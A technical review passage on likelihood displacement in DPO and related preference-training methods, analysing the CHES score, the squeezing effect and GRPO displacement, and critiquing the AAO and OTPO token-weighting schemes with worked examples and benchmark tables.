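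Repeated training on a single prompt is an extreme test, and its numbers can't be used to predict what happens in a normal training run. But displacement occurred with one token and one prompt in a model with 8 billion parameters, which rules out some explanations other researchers had proposed, namely long responses, conflicts between training examples and models that were too small. Razin and colleagues found similar results without the initial training on preferred answers, and with another preference loss, IPO.

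One explanation is that training changes the hidden state from which the model predicts the answer. To make a token more probable, training moves the hidden state towards that token's output vector and away from the probability-weighted average of all output vectors. The chosen and rejected answers follow the same prompt, so the hidden state and the average are the same for both. When DPO subtracts the rejected token's direction from the chosen token's, the average cancels, and the hidden state moves in the direction of the chosen token's output vector minus the rejected token's.

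Suppose the output vectors are (−1, 1) for "No", (−1.2, 1) for "Never" and (1, 1) for "Yes". The first entry roughly represents agreement, and "Never" is a stronger form of "No". The hidden state moves along

(−1, 1) − (−1.2, 1) = (0.2, 0)

This is a step towards agreement, because "No" differs from "Never" only in expressing less disagreement. Each word's score changes by the inner product of its output vector with the step. "No" falls by 0.2, "Never" falls by 0.24 and "Yes" rises by 0.2. The gap between "No" and "Never" has widened, which is the aim of DPO, but the score of "Yes" has risen relative to both.

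"No" becomes less likely for the same reason as the chosen response in the second row of the first table. The inner product of the output vectors for "No" and "Never" is 2.2, and the squared length of the vector for "No" is only 2.

DPO changes the output vectors as well as the hidden state. It adds the hidden state to the vector for "No", which raises that word's score by the squared length of the hidden state, and subtracts the hidden state from the vector for "Never". The theorem of Yuan and colleagues includes only this change to the output vectors, so the chosen token always becomes more likely. Razin and colleagues prove the same for a fixed hidden state.

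Whether the log-probability of "No" rises or falls depends on which of the two pushes is larger. Suppose the hidden state is (0, 0.3), so that the three words are equally probable. The change in the hidden state alone would lower the log-probability of "No" by 0.12, and the change in the output vectors raises it by 0.3² = 0.09. Overall, the log-probability of "No" falls by 0.03, that of "Never" falls by 0.25, and that of "Yes" rises by 0.28. If the hidden state were (0, 1) instead, the change in the output vectors would raise the log-probability of "No" by 1, so it would rise by 0.88 overall, and that of "Yes" would still rise by 0.28.

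The theory treats the hidden state as something training can adjust directly. In a real model, training can change it only through the parameters of the layers that compute it, and these changes also affect other prompts. The relative size of the upward and downward pushes therefore has to be measured in experiments. The falls in the table show that the downward push can be the larger of the two.

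### A similarity score for whole responses

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a formula with one term for each pairing of tokens, similar to the 49 pairings above. Each term is the inner product of the hidden states from which the model predicts the two tokens, multiplied by a coefficient between −2 and 2. The coefficient depends on the tokens and the model's predictions. In the models and datasets they measured, most coefficients were positive, so they replaced all of them with 1. The result is the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

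CHES = (sum of chosen hidden states) · (sum of rejected hidden states) − squared length of the sum of chosen hidden states

A high score predicts a large fall in the chosen response's probability. Like the condition of Yuan and colleagues, the score compares an inner product between the two responses with a squared norm for the chosen one, but it requires only a forward pass over the responses and no gradients.

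The score depends heavily on the number of tokens in each response. Suppose the chosen response has two tokens with hidden states (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Their sum is (1.8, 0.6), which has a squared norm of 3.6. If the rejected response has three tokens with hidden states (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, 0.6), the inner product of the two sums is 5.4, and subtracting 3.6 gives a score of 1.8. If the rejected response has only the first token, the inner product is 1.8 and the score is −1.8. A second version of the score, which uses the average hidden state of each response instead of the sum, is zero in both cases, so the whole difference was due to the number of tokens.

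To test the original score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback and took five subsets of 512 pairs, from the lowest scores to the highest. They trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on each subset separately with DPO. In every model, the higher the scores in the subset, the more the probability of the chosen responses fell. With the lowest-scoring subset, the chosen responses became more likely. They obtained similar results on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm, and with IPO.

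They repeated the test with two other measures of similarity. One was edit distance, the number of changes that turn one response into the other, adjusted for length. The other was the inner product of the hidden states at the end of the two responses. Neither measure identified the harmful pairs. The preferred responses became more likely in almost all of the subsets selected with these measures, and the few decreases were small.

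Pal and colleagues had earlier linked displacement to small edit distances, and the GPT-2 experiments also use responses that differ in a single word. Edit distance can matter when everything else is equal, as in those controlled settings, but other differences between pairs seem to matter more in ordinary preference data.

One of these differences may be length. The rejected response was often the longer one in pairs with high CHES scores and the shorter one in pairs with low scores. Razin and colleagues attribute this to the hidden states of current models, which nearly always have positive inner products with each other (over 99 per cent of the time for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so each additional rejected token tends to raise the score. Neither of the two alternative measures was length, so the test doesn't show how closely a simple comparison of lengths would have matched the score's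 success. The averaged version of the score did help when they trained a model to refuse unsafe requests, which suggests that length isn't the whole explanation.

The test is evidence against token weights based on surface similarity. The number of matching words poorly predicted which pairs cause displacement, and a scheme based on matching words or similar input embeddings uses much the same information. Switching to hidden states is not enough by itself, since the hidden states at the end of the responses did no better. However, the test was about choosing pairs, and a measure that fails to rank pairs could still help to rank the tokens within a pair.

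The formula of Yuan and colleagues gives a more direct test for a token weight. For a token that occurs in both responses, let g be the gradient of its log-probability in the chosen response and k the gradient in the rejected one. If both copies get a weight of zero, the change in the chosen response's log-probability loses s × a·g and gains s × a·k. Removing the token therefore helps the chosen response only if a·k is larger than a·g, meaning that the rejected copy lowered the chosen response's log-probability more than the chosen copy raised it. This can hold for one pair of identical words and not for another, as "capital" and "Australia" showed in the earlier example, so a match between words isn't enough to decide whether removing them would help.

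The CHES score can't supply such weights either, because it replaces every coefficient with 1. The model predicts "Canberra" and "Sydney" from the same hidden state, so the score counts the pair as a source of displacement. But with four equally likely candidates, the true coefficient is −0.25, which means the pair helps the chosen response. The approximation may work for a response with hundreds of tokens but still be wrong about the few that matter most.

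### The squeezing effect

Displacement can also begin with a rejected token that resembles nothing in the chosen response. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) describe a "squeezing effect" that can occur when training makes one token less likely. This raises the other tokens' scores in proportion to their probabilities, so a token that is already likely gets most of the increase. After softmax rescales the probabilities, the most likely token may gain probability while all the others lose it.

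In the following invented example, four tokens are possible at one position, and DPO lowers the probability of one that is already unlikely. The last two columns give the change in each token's log-probability per unit of step size.

| Token | Probability | Push on rejected token only | Pushes on both tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest token | 0.80 | +0.15 | −0.14 |
| Chosen token | 0.15 | −0.50 | +0.86 |
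| Another token | 0.04 | −0.61 | −0.14 |
| Rejected token | 0.01 | −1.64 | −1.14 |

By itself, the push on the rejected token lowers the chosen token and raises only the most likely one. This effect depends on how unlikely the rejected token is. If its probability were 0.5 and the other three tokens had probabilities of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, the same push would raise all three, including the chosen token by 0.29.

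Ren and Sutherland prove that the rejected token loses probability and that the most likely other token gains it. They also describe a trend for the remaining tokens to lose probability, which is stronger when probability is already concentrated on a few tokens or the rejected token is unlikely. They suggest this effect explains why every response they tracked in their DPO experiments became less likely, including variations on the chosen and rejected ones. The probability may have moved to whatever was already most likely, which could also explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after too much DPO.

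The last column of the table shows the limit of this explanation. When DPO also pushes the chosen token up, the effects on the other tokens' scores cancel, and the chosen token becomes more likely. This always happens with one-token responses and a fixed hidden state, so Razin and colleagues argue that squeezing can't fully explain displacement. In their "No" and "Never" experiments, the chosen token becomes less likely only because the hidden state changes.

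In longer responses, the two pushes act in different contexts after the first token where the responses differ, so they no longer have to cancel. Squeezing could then help make the preferred response less likely. Ren and Sutherland say squeezing becomes more complicated with both pushes and many tokens, and they leave a detailed analysis to future work.

A rejected response from another model or a person is more likely to contain tokens that are improbable under the trained model. Ren and Sutherland see this as one reason DPO often works better on the model's own responses. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) extends the analysis to models that process images as well as text. It attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that are already improbable under the model. DPO's shared coefficient shrinks for pairs with easy negatives, but often not enough to control the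 rejected gradient. On this account, squeezing comes from the size of that gradient and is not an inherent flaw of learning from preferences.

Similarity weights don't address this problem, because a strange word in the rejected response usually has no close match in the chosen one. A scheme that reduces the weight of matching tokens would therefore leave the strange word at full weight.

### Effects across pairs and in reinforcement learning

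Training on one preference pair can also lower the probability of the chosen response to a different prompt. Razin and colleagues analysed this for one-token responses. It can happen when a token is the right answer to one prompt and the wrong answer to another, but also when the pairs don't contradict each other. Suppose "No" is the chosen answer to the first prompt, and "Yes" is chosen over "Maybe" in a second pair. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.2 and "Maybe" 0.05 after the first prompt, training on the second pair makes "Yes" more likely there and "No" less likely. This happens whenever the two prompts have hidden states with a positive inner product, as almost all the prompts in their study did.

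*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) measured a related effect for full responses. One training step on a single pair made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and had almost no effect on an unrelated response. A response similar in meaning also became more likely. The paper calls this semantic spillover and suggests it may cause displacement. The test shows only the spillover, because the chosen response did not become less likely.

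A similar problem occurs in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. The model answers each question several times, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average and discourages the rest. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that correct answers often gained very little probability or lost some. It calls this lazy likelihood displacement, which is defined more broadly than likelihood displacement in DPO because it includes small gains.

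*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) examined the two worst-affected examples from training a model to answer questions with a search tool. In one, the correct and incorrect attempts differed only in their final answers, "North Queensland Cowboys" and "North Queensland". Training discouraged the whole incorrect attempt, including the parts that nearly matched the correct one. In the other, the incorrect attempt was longer than the correct one and began with a long stretch of improbable text, so its many large gradients dominated the update. Because the two examples were chosen for their severity, they don't show how common either problem is, but they illustrate that displacement can occur with or without close similarity between the responses.

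Much of this work scores whole responses or pairs, but weighting tokens requires knowing which ones are harmful. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) partly addresses this for GRPO. It uses a simplified model similar to that of Razin and colleagues to define an influence score for each token, which can identify harmful tokens before the training step.

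## Lowering the weight of tokens that have a close match

Ambiguity Awareness Optimization (AAO) modifies DPO to give little or no weight to tokens that have a close match in the other response. Li, Yin and colleagues, who presented it in November 2025 at EMNLP, a natural language processing conference, believe that such "ambiguous" content limits DPO's performance. They report large gains over standard DPO on chat benchmarks. However, some of their formulas can't work as printed, and when Dutulescu and colleagues tested AAO on another model in 2026, it scored slightly lower than standard DPO.

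### From embeddings to weights

AAO computes the cosine similarity between the input embeddings of every chosen token and every rejected token, then scores each token by its closest match in the other response. A token that occurs in both responses has a similarity of 1 to its copy, so it gets the highest possible score.

Two thresholds divide the tokens into three groups. Li, Yin and colleagues call a token ambiguous if its similarity S is above the upper threshold a, key if S is below the lower threshold b, and transitional if S lies in between. The weights are:

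- ambiguous tokens: (1 − S)²
- transitional tokens: 1
- key tokens: 1 + S

The aim is to suppress redundant tokens and emphasise those that carry the judge's preference. Transitional tokens keep their standard weight, partly because changing it brought no benefit in the experiments.

Fixed thresholds might not suit every question, so a small neural network sets a and b from the language model's next-token scores. It keeps both between 0 and 1, with a above b. The network can learn only if a small change in a threshold produces a small change in the weights, but under the three rules above a token's weight either stays the same or jumps. AAO therefore replaces the jumps with steep slopes:

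weight = (1 − S)² × A + (1 + S) × B + (1 − A − B)

where A = σ(200 × (S − a)) and B = σ(200 × (b − S))

A is close to 1 for tokens above the upper threshold and close to 0 for all others. B does the same for tokens below the lower threshold. The table uses a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, the values Dutulescu and colleagues chose for their test.

| Similarity to best match | Group | Weight with jumps | Weight with slopes |
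|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | key | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | key | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 0.29 | key | 1.29 | 1.26 |
| 0.50 | transitional | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | transitional | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.61 | ambiguous | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | ambiguous | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | ambiguous | 0 | 0 |

The slopes are so steep that only tokens very close to a threshold can help train it. Raising a by 0.001 raises the weight of a token exactly at the threshold by about 0.04, but changes the weight of a token 0.1 away by less than a billionth. Identical tokens, which have a similarity of 1, contribute almost nothing to the network's training unless a is already close to 1.

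For the pair "The capital of Australia is Canberra." and "The capital of Australia is Sydney.", AAO gives the six shared tokens a weight of 0 in both responses. This changes the effect of only the full stop, because the contributions of the five tokens before the cities already cancel in standard DPO.

The weights of "Canberra" and "Sydney" depend on how similar their embeddings are. Words that can replace each other in a sentence, including opposites such as "positive" and "negative", tend to have similar embeddings. If the two city names have a similarity of 0.7, each gets a weight of 0.09, and AAO removes more than nine tenths of the push on the only two words that matter. If their similarity is 0.5, both keep a weight of 1. Li, Yin and colleagues don't report how similar near-synonyms or competing answers typically are in the models they used, or what values the learned thresholds took.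 If few pairs of different words have a similarity above the upper threshold, AAO mostly deletes shared tokens from the loss.

### Problems in the printed formulas

The table above uses plain cosine similarity. The published formula adds a normalisation step that gives every token the same score. It subtracts a token's lowest similarity from each of its similarities, then divides by the range between its highest and lowest. If "Canberra" has similarities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 to three rejected tokens, they become 0, 0.25 and 1. The formula then takes the largest value as the token's score, which is always 1, whether the best match was an identical word or a barely related one.

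Taken literally, the formula gives every token a weight of 0 when the score is 1. The weighted margin is then zero for every pair, and the DPO loss stays at log 2 whatever probabilities the model assigns to the two responses.

In the accompanying text, Li, Yin and colleagues write that they normalise over all the similarities between the two responses. If they mean a single minimum and maximum for the whole pair, tokens do get different scores. With a lowest similarity of −0.1 and a highest of 1, a token whose best match is 0.5 gets a score of 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. But even in a pair without any shared tokens, the two most similar tokens score 1 and lose all their weight, however little they have in common. A pair of one-token responses such as "No" and "Never" has only one similarity, so the formula divides zero by zero.

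Li, Yin and colleagues give the same formula in the conference proceedings as in their preprint. Their code, in the repository InsLin/AAO, would show which version they ran. Two other slips are harmless because the surrounding text makes the intended meaning clear. The condition for transitional tokens has its inequality reversed, and one sentence says DPO aims to lower the probability of preferred responses and raise that of dispreferred ones.

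The rule for key tokens is a more serious problem because it partly works against its own aim. Key tokens are meant to be the most distinctive words in a response, yet their weight, 1 + S, grows with their similarity to tokens in the other response. A key token with no similar token in the other response gets a weight of 1, the same as a transitional token, while one with a similarity of 0.29 gets 1.29. A rule such as 2 − S would have given more weight to the more distinctive tokens.

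The paper is also unclear about what the weights multiply. A figure caption describes them as part of the cross-entropy loss, which suggests that they multiply log-probabilities, as in the general weighted margin. In the main text, they multiply the model's output scores before softmax. The two versions agree at weights of 0 and 1 but can differ greatly in between. Suppose the model gives "of" a probability of 0.98 and AAO gives it a weight of 0.01. In standard DPO, the push on the token's score is proportional to 1 − 0.98 = 0.02. A weight on the log-probability reduces this to 0.0002. A weight on the scores flattens the whole distribution, so the probability of "of" drops to nearly zero and the push is about 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, which is half the standard value instead of the intended hundredth.

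### Two additional losses

AAO adds two more loss terms that are supposed to train the thresholds. The first, the contrastive suppression loss, multiplies each token's vector by its weight, then averages the cosine similarity over all pairs of chosen and rejected tokens. Training would lower this average, ideally by adjusting the thresholds to suppress the tokens the two responses have in common.

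Cosine similarity can't do this, because it depends only on the directions of the vectors. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and multiplying the second by 0.01 doesn't change it. The average is the same for any positive weights, so the term can't help the network learn where to put the thresholds. (At a weight of zero, the cosine is undefined, and software usually returns 0.) An inner product would have avoided the problem, because it shrinks along with the weights.

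The term could still change the language model. If the term's gradient reaches the token vectors, training pushes apart the vectors of different words in the two responses, including near-synonyms. That would alter the similarities AAO uses to set its weights.

The second term, the preference reward enhancement loss, is minus the summed log-probability of the chosen response, which is the standard supervised fine-tuning loss. It doesn't involve the rejected response or token similarity. Dutulescu and colleagues note that two earlier groups added a likelihood term on the chosen response to DPO, to stop that response from becoming less likely. Some or all of AAO's gains could therefore come from this term.

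Li, Yin and colleagues give no coefficient for the term, which could be very strong. With a coefficient of 1, it would push every chosen token up with a strength of 1, whereas standard DPO with β = 0.1 starts with a strength of 0.05. The imitation signal would then be 20 times as strong as the preference signal, and AAO would be closer to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses than to DPO.

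The term's effect on the thresholds depends on where the weights enter. If they multiply the log-probabilities, a token with zero weight adds nothing to the loss, so the network can reduce the loss by lowering the upper threshold and suppressing more tokens. If they multiply the output scores, a weight of zero makes all tokens in the vocabulary equally likely. With Llama 3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, each then has a log-probability of −11.8, far lower than that of almost any ordinary word. The network would then reduce the loss by raising the threshold and suppressing fewer tokens. The printed formula contains no weights. If it is correct, the term affects only the language model.

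### The reported gains

Li, Yin and colleagues tested AAO on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, each in a base and an instruct version. They fine-tuned the base models on UltraChat-200k, a dataset of conversations, and used the instruct models as released. They then trained all four on UltraFeedback. They compared AAO with standard DPO and six other methods, three that treat a response as a whole (IPO, KTO and SimPO) and three that work on individual tokens (TDPO, RTO and TIS-DPO). SimPO, the strongest of the six on most measures, drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token. As a control, they ran DPO with random token weights.

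| Model | Benchmark | DPO | Random weights | SimPO | AAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 22.5 | 19.1 | 27.5 | 28.4 |
| Llama base | Arena-Hard | 26.0 | 25.4 | 30.6 | 41.0 |
| Llama instruct | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 45.9 | 36.4 | 47.5 | 48.1 |
| Llama instruct | Arena-Hard | 29.6 | 27.9 | 33.5 | 42.7 |
| Mistral base | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 20.5 | 17.7 | 24.4 | 25.0 |
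| Mistral base | Arena-Hard | 8.1 | 8.6 | 9.7 | 13.6 |
| Mistral instruct | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 32.6 | 30.1 | 35.9 | 36.7 |
| Mistral instruct | Arena-Hard | 17.0 | 16.8 | 22.6 | 24.2 |

AAO had the highest score in every row. It also scored highest on MT-Bench, where an AI judge rates answers from 1 to 10, beating standard DPO by 0.14 to 0.20 points. To test safety, the researchers trained the models on HH-RLHF, gave them harmful requests and had the classifier Llama-Guard check the answers. The share of harmless answers from the Llama base model was 83.1 per cent with standard DPO and 91.3 per cent with AAO. The other three models were already above 95 per cent with standard DPO and gained 0.5 to 2.3 percentage points with AAO.

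The size of these gains depends on the comparison. On the length-controlled win rate, AAO beats SimPO by less than one point in all four models. With 805 questions, a win rate of 28 per cent has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, so none of these differences is convincing by itself. On Arena-Hard, AAO's lead over SimPO is about 10 points for the Llama models but only 1.6 for the Mistral instruct model. The 15-point gain over DPO for the Llama base model is too large to be due to chance in the selection of Arena-Hard's 500 prompts.

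Longer answers might explain part of AAO's gains on Arena-Hard, where the reported win rates are not corrected for length. Li, Yin and colleagues claim that AAO doesn't markedly increase length, but they report no lengths. The AlpacaEval results offer indirect evidence, since a raw win rate above the length-controlled one usually means that the answers were long. For the Llama base model, the gap between the two rates is about 12 points with AAO and 9 with standard DPO. For the Mistral instruct model, the raw rate is 4 points below the length-controlled rate with DPO and 2 points above it with AAO. For the Llama instruct model, however, the gap moves in the other direction and AAO still gains 13 points on Arena-Hard, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The gain of up to 8.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 reported in the paper's abstract is in raw win rate; the largest length-controlled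 gain over DPO is 5.9 points.

The paper gives one score for each model and method, with no standard deviations or repeated runs, so readers can't tell how much the scores would change with a different random seed. It doesn't report β, and the researchers didn't test standard DPO at several β values, so a weaker constraint to stay near the reference model could explain part of the gains. They took the settings for each competing method from the paper that introduced it, so some of these methods may have done worse because their settings didn't suit the models.

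### Which part of the method helped

Random weights reduced the length-controlled win rate in all four models, by 2.5 to 9.5 points compared with standard DPO, which suggests that AAO's gains don't come from uneven weights as such. But random weights are a weak control, because they can do damage themselves. If each token gets an independent weight between 0 and 1, the weights of two identical tokens differ by a third on average, so training arbitrarily raises or lowers the probability of tokens in a shared opening. AAO avoids this by giving both copies a weight of zero. A better control would give both copies of a shared token the same random weight, or shuffle AAO's weights among the tokens that aren't shared.

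The control also shows the problem with raw win rates. In the Llama base model, random weights raised the raw AlpacaEval win rate from 31.3 to 34.0 per cent but lowered the length-controlled rate from 22.5 to 19.1 per cent.

Li, Yin and colleagues also tried five other curves that turn similarity into weights, apparently on the Llama base model, since the figures for the proposed curve match the main results. Functions 4 and 5 follow the same strategy as AAO but also change the weights of transitional tokens.

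| Weighting | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | AlpacaEval 2 (raw) | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 22.5 | 31.3 | 7.36 | 26.0 |
| Function 1 | 22.7 | 28.5 | 6.94 | 29.5 |
| Function 2 | 23.7 | 32.4 | 7.14 | 32.4 |
| Function 3 | 18.6 | 14.5 | 6.87 | 24.7 |
| Function 4 | 28.0 | 37.2 | 7.42 | 38.8 |
| Function 5 | 27.3 | 35.2 | 7.47 | 37.5 |
| AAO | 28.4 | 40.2 | 7.52 | 41.0 |

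This is the best evidence in the paper that the weights matter. Function 3 did worse than standard DPO on every measure, so if all six versions included the same likelihood term, that term can't be the only cause of the gains. The paper doesn't specify whether they did. The evidence for the exact shape of the curve is weaker. Function 4 comes within half a point of AAO on the length-controlled win rate, and without repeated runs, a difference that small is little evidence that AAO is better. The proposed curve is also the best of six on the same benchmarks used in the main comparison, which makes its lead look somewhat larger than it would on new questions.

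Li, Yin and colleagues also removed the additional losses, first one at a time and then together, and conclude from a bar chart of the results that performance is best with both. This is hard to explain from the contrastive loss as printed, which can't influence the weights. Removing it could have mattered because the term changes the model's token vectors, because the code differs from the formula, or because of random variation between runs. The paper doesn't test standard DPO with the likelihood term added and all token weights left at 1, which would separate the effect of the weights from that of the imitation signal.

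AAO adds little overhead. Training Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback took 78.12 minutes with AAO and 77.81 with standard DPO, an increase of 0.4 per cent. The network that sets the thresholds takes up 62.5 megabytes.

In a final experiment, Li, Yin and colleagues plot the models' next-token probabilities after training to study the squeezing effect, the concentration of probability on the most likely token. AAO produced a more concentrated distribution than DPO, with an entropy (a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability) of 5.616 compared with 5.965. This contradicts their conclusion that AAO reduces the effect. They also observed that DPO lowered the probability of the most likely token and raised the others, which is the opposite of what Ren and Sutherland described. The likelihood term could explain AAO's lower entropy, since learning to imitate particular responses concentrates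 probability on their tokens.

There was little reason to expect AAO to prevent squeezing, because it doesn't weaken the downward push on strange words in the rejected response. If such a word has a similarity of 0.2 to its best match, AAO strengthens the push by a fifth.

### A test on a different model

Dutulescu and colleagues included AAO among the baselines for their method, which weights rejected tokens by gradients. They trained the supervised version of Olmo 3 7B Instruct on about 209,000 preference pairs from its developers' DPO data. They measured accuracy on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, programming and factual questions, rather than asking a judge to compare answers. They report averages over three runs with different random seeds.

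| Benchmark | Before preference training | DPO | AAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 5.73 | 6.28 | 6.67 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 6.88 | 8.33 | 7.88 |
| MATH | 67.70 | 68.69 | 68.59 |
| Omega 500 (mathematics) | 11.53 | 12.27 | 11.93 |
| AGI Eval (reasoning) | 58.51 | 60.31 | 59.14 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 44.40 | 45.45 | 44.87 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 68.84 | 71.63 | 71.32 |
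| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 20.30 | 21.36 | 20.92 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 56.38 | 56.71 | 56.45 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 31.47 | 33.26 | 30.88 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 66.75 | 66.91 | 67.09 |
| Average | 39.86 | 41.02 | 40.52 |

AAO improved on the starting model, but by only a little over half as much as standard DPO. It scored below DPO on nine of the 11 benchmarks, mostly by less than one standard deviation. Without GPQA, the difference between their average scores shrinks from 0.50 to 0.31 points.

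If the benchmarks vary independently, the reported standard deviations give a standard error of about 0.18 for the difference in averages, so a gap of 0.50 is unlikely to be noise from the seeds. But the starting model has similar standard deviations even though it was not retrained, so at least some of the spread comes from the evaluation. If Dutulescu and colleagues trained only one model per method and evaluated it three times, the variation between training runs is unknown here too.

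Dutulescu and colleagues also departed from the original method by fixing the thresholds at 0.6 and 0.3 instead of training a network to set them. It isn't clear that this is a disadvantage, given the problems with the losses that are supposed to train the network. They also don't mention the two additional losses. If they left these out, their version of AAO had no likelihood term, and the test comes closer to measuring the effect of the token weights alone. In that case, the result would fit the suspicion that some of the original gains came from the likelihood term, but the model, the training data and the benchmarks also changed.

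The change of benchmark matters most. Win rates and accuracy can move in opposite directions, as they did in the DPO stage of Ettinger and colleagues, so AAO could do well in chat and poorly on these benchmarks. Dutulescu and colleagues list the lack of judge-based benchmarks as a limitation. Their result is evidence against AAO being a general improvement on DPO, but it doesn't refute the chat results. Both groups also compared their own method with baselines they had less reason to tune.

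### Words that match in the wrong place

Dutulescu and colleagues object, more basically, that AAO relies on input embeddings, which ignore context. AAO treats a rejected token as shared if the same token occurs anywhere in the chosen response, even if the token is correct there and wrong in the rejected response. In their arithmetic example, the rejected response wrongly uses 2 as an operand, but AAO counts the mistake as shared content because the chosen response has 2 as its first operand.

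An invented arithmetic example has the same structure. Someone has 2 apples and buys 3 more. The chosen response is "2 + 3 = 5" and the rejected one is "2 + 2 = 4". The mistake in the rejected response is its second "2", which has an exact match at the start of the chosen response, so AAO gives it a weight of 0. If different digits have a similarity of 0.5, the only tokens that keep their weight are "3" and "5" in the chosen response and "4" in the rejected one. AAO therefore no longer directly penalises the mistake, but it still penalises "4", which is the correct answer to 2 + 2.

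The wrong operand still becomes somewhat less likely, because it competes with "3" for the same position. Suppose that after "2 +" the model gives "3" a probability of 0.5 and "2" a probability of 0.3. Raising "3" lowers the score of "2" by 0.3 (in units of step size). Standard DPO also pushes "2" down directly, which lowers its score by another 0.7, so AAO corrects the mistake at less than a third of the speed of standard DPO.

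If the responses use different word orders, there may be no such competition. In "Sydney is the capital of Australia", AAO gives zero or almost zero weight to every token except perhaps "Sydney". The model learns not to begin its answer with "Sydney", but it gets almost no direct training against "capital" after "Sydney is the", where the sentence becomes false. Correct answers that begin with "Sydney", such as "Sydney is the largest city, but the capital is Canberra", also become less likely. The low weights protect words like "Australia", whose probability in the chosen response standard DPO can reduce by mistake, but they also apply to "capital" because both words have an exact match. AAO also can't directly discourage a response from repeating a correct sentence five times, since every copy of every word matches the original.

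Response length also affects the weights. A token is more likely to find a match in a long response than in a short one, so tokens in the shorter response tend to get lower weights. Suppose the chosen response has 50 tokens and the rejected one has 200, and any two tokens have a 1 per cent chance of being identical. A chosen token then has an 87 per cent chance of finding an exact match among the 200 rejected tokens, while a rejected token has only a 39 per cent chance among the 50 chosen ones. If tokens with an exact match get a weight of 0 and the rest keep a weight of 1, the total weight is about 7 for the chosen response and 121 for the rejected one. The rejected response has four times as many tokens but 18 times the weight. Real tokens don't match at random, but the rejected response still gets disproportionate weight whenever it is longer, which adds to the risk of displacement.

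## Raising the weight of tokens that match

OTPO, a weighting scheme built on optimal transport, does the opposite of AAO and gives the most weight to tokens with a close counterpart in the other response. Li, Huzhang and colleagues presented it in July 2025 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, four months before AAO. They report a higher length-controlled win rate than standard DPO for every model and dataset they tried. But in their ablation, most of the gain comes from giving the two responses the same total weight, which doesn't require measuring similarity. Shopee, the online retailer where most of them worked, later adopted OTPO for its own language model, according to *Compass-v3* (2025).

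### The majority-vote argument

Li, Huzhang and colleagues reason that because an answer can be worded in many ways, content that appears in both responses is probably relevant to the question. They compare this to majority voting, which selects the most frequent answer. They expect the argument to hold best when the same model wrote both responses.

In an example from the OTPO paper, the prompt asks for the capital of France. The chosen response names Paris in a full sentence and adds that the city is known for its art, culture and history. The rejected response gives Paris as a guess, then lists writers born there. OTPO gives weights above 1.5 to "The capital of France is Paris", 0.8 to 0.9 to "city" and the full stop, and less than 0.7 to the remarks about art and writers.

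The weak point of the argument is that a token can be important to the answer without explaining why one response was preferred. Both responses say Paris, so the judge must have preferred the first for some other reason, perhaps because the second says "I guess". Majority voting helps to find the right answer, but DPO has to learn why one response is better than another, and two responses can also make the same mistake.

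Li, Huzhang and colleagues support their weights with a test on ArmoRM, a reward model. They replaced one token at a time with padding, measured how far the reward fell, and found a correlation of 0.76 between these drops and OTPO's weights. The weights seem to be higher on tokens that contribute more to a response's reward. But they may still be a poor guide to the difference in reward between two responses, since the rejected response is also rewarded for naming Paris.

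### Optimal transport

Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving goods at the lowest cost. Suppose two bakeries have ten loaves each, and two cafés want ten each. A transport plan is a table with a row for each bakery and a column for each café, and each cell holds the number of loaves that go from that bakery to that café. The cost of a plan is the number of loaves in each cell times the distance they travel, added up over all the cells. If each bakery is next door to a different café, the lowest-cost plan sends each bakery's loaves to the café next door.

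OTPO uses an optimal transport plan in which chosen tokens provide the supply and rejected tokens the demand. The distance between two tokens is the straight-line distance between their hidden states in the model's last layer. Every token starts with a supply or demand of 1, which is its weight in standard DPO. Its new weight is the total of its row or column in the transport plan.

Ordinary optimal transport would be useless for this purpose. It requires each bakery to send exactly what it has, so every row would add up to 1 and no weight would change. It also has no solution when the two responses differ in length, which is the reason Li, Huzhang and colleagues give for using an unbalanced version. In unbalanced optimal transport, a token can send or receive more or less than 1 in return for a penalty. Tokens with a near counterpart then move more, and tokens far from everything move less.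 The plan minimises

Σ amount × distance + ε₁ × Σ amount × log(amount) + ε₂ × (penalties for row and column totals)

The second term spreads each token's amount over several counterparts. The penalty for a total t is t log t − t + 1, which is zero when t is 1. Li, Huzhang and colleagues set ε₂ to 0.2 and ε₁ to 1 or 0.1, depending on the dataset. Finally, OTPO rescales the plan so that the weights in each response add up to the number of tokens in the shorter response.

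Take the chosen response "Canberra." and the rejected response "Canberra, probably", with two and three tokens. Both copies of "Canberra" have the same context and therefore the same hidden state, so the distance between them is 0. Assume that all other distances are 2 and that ε₁ is 1. The best plan moves 0.88 in total, and OTPO scales this up to 2, the length of the shorter response:

| Chosen token | to "Canberra" | to "," | to "probably" | Weight |
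|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 1.05 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.41 |
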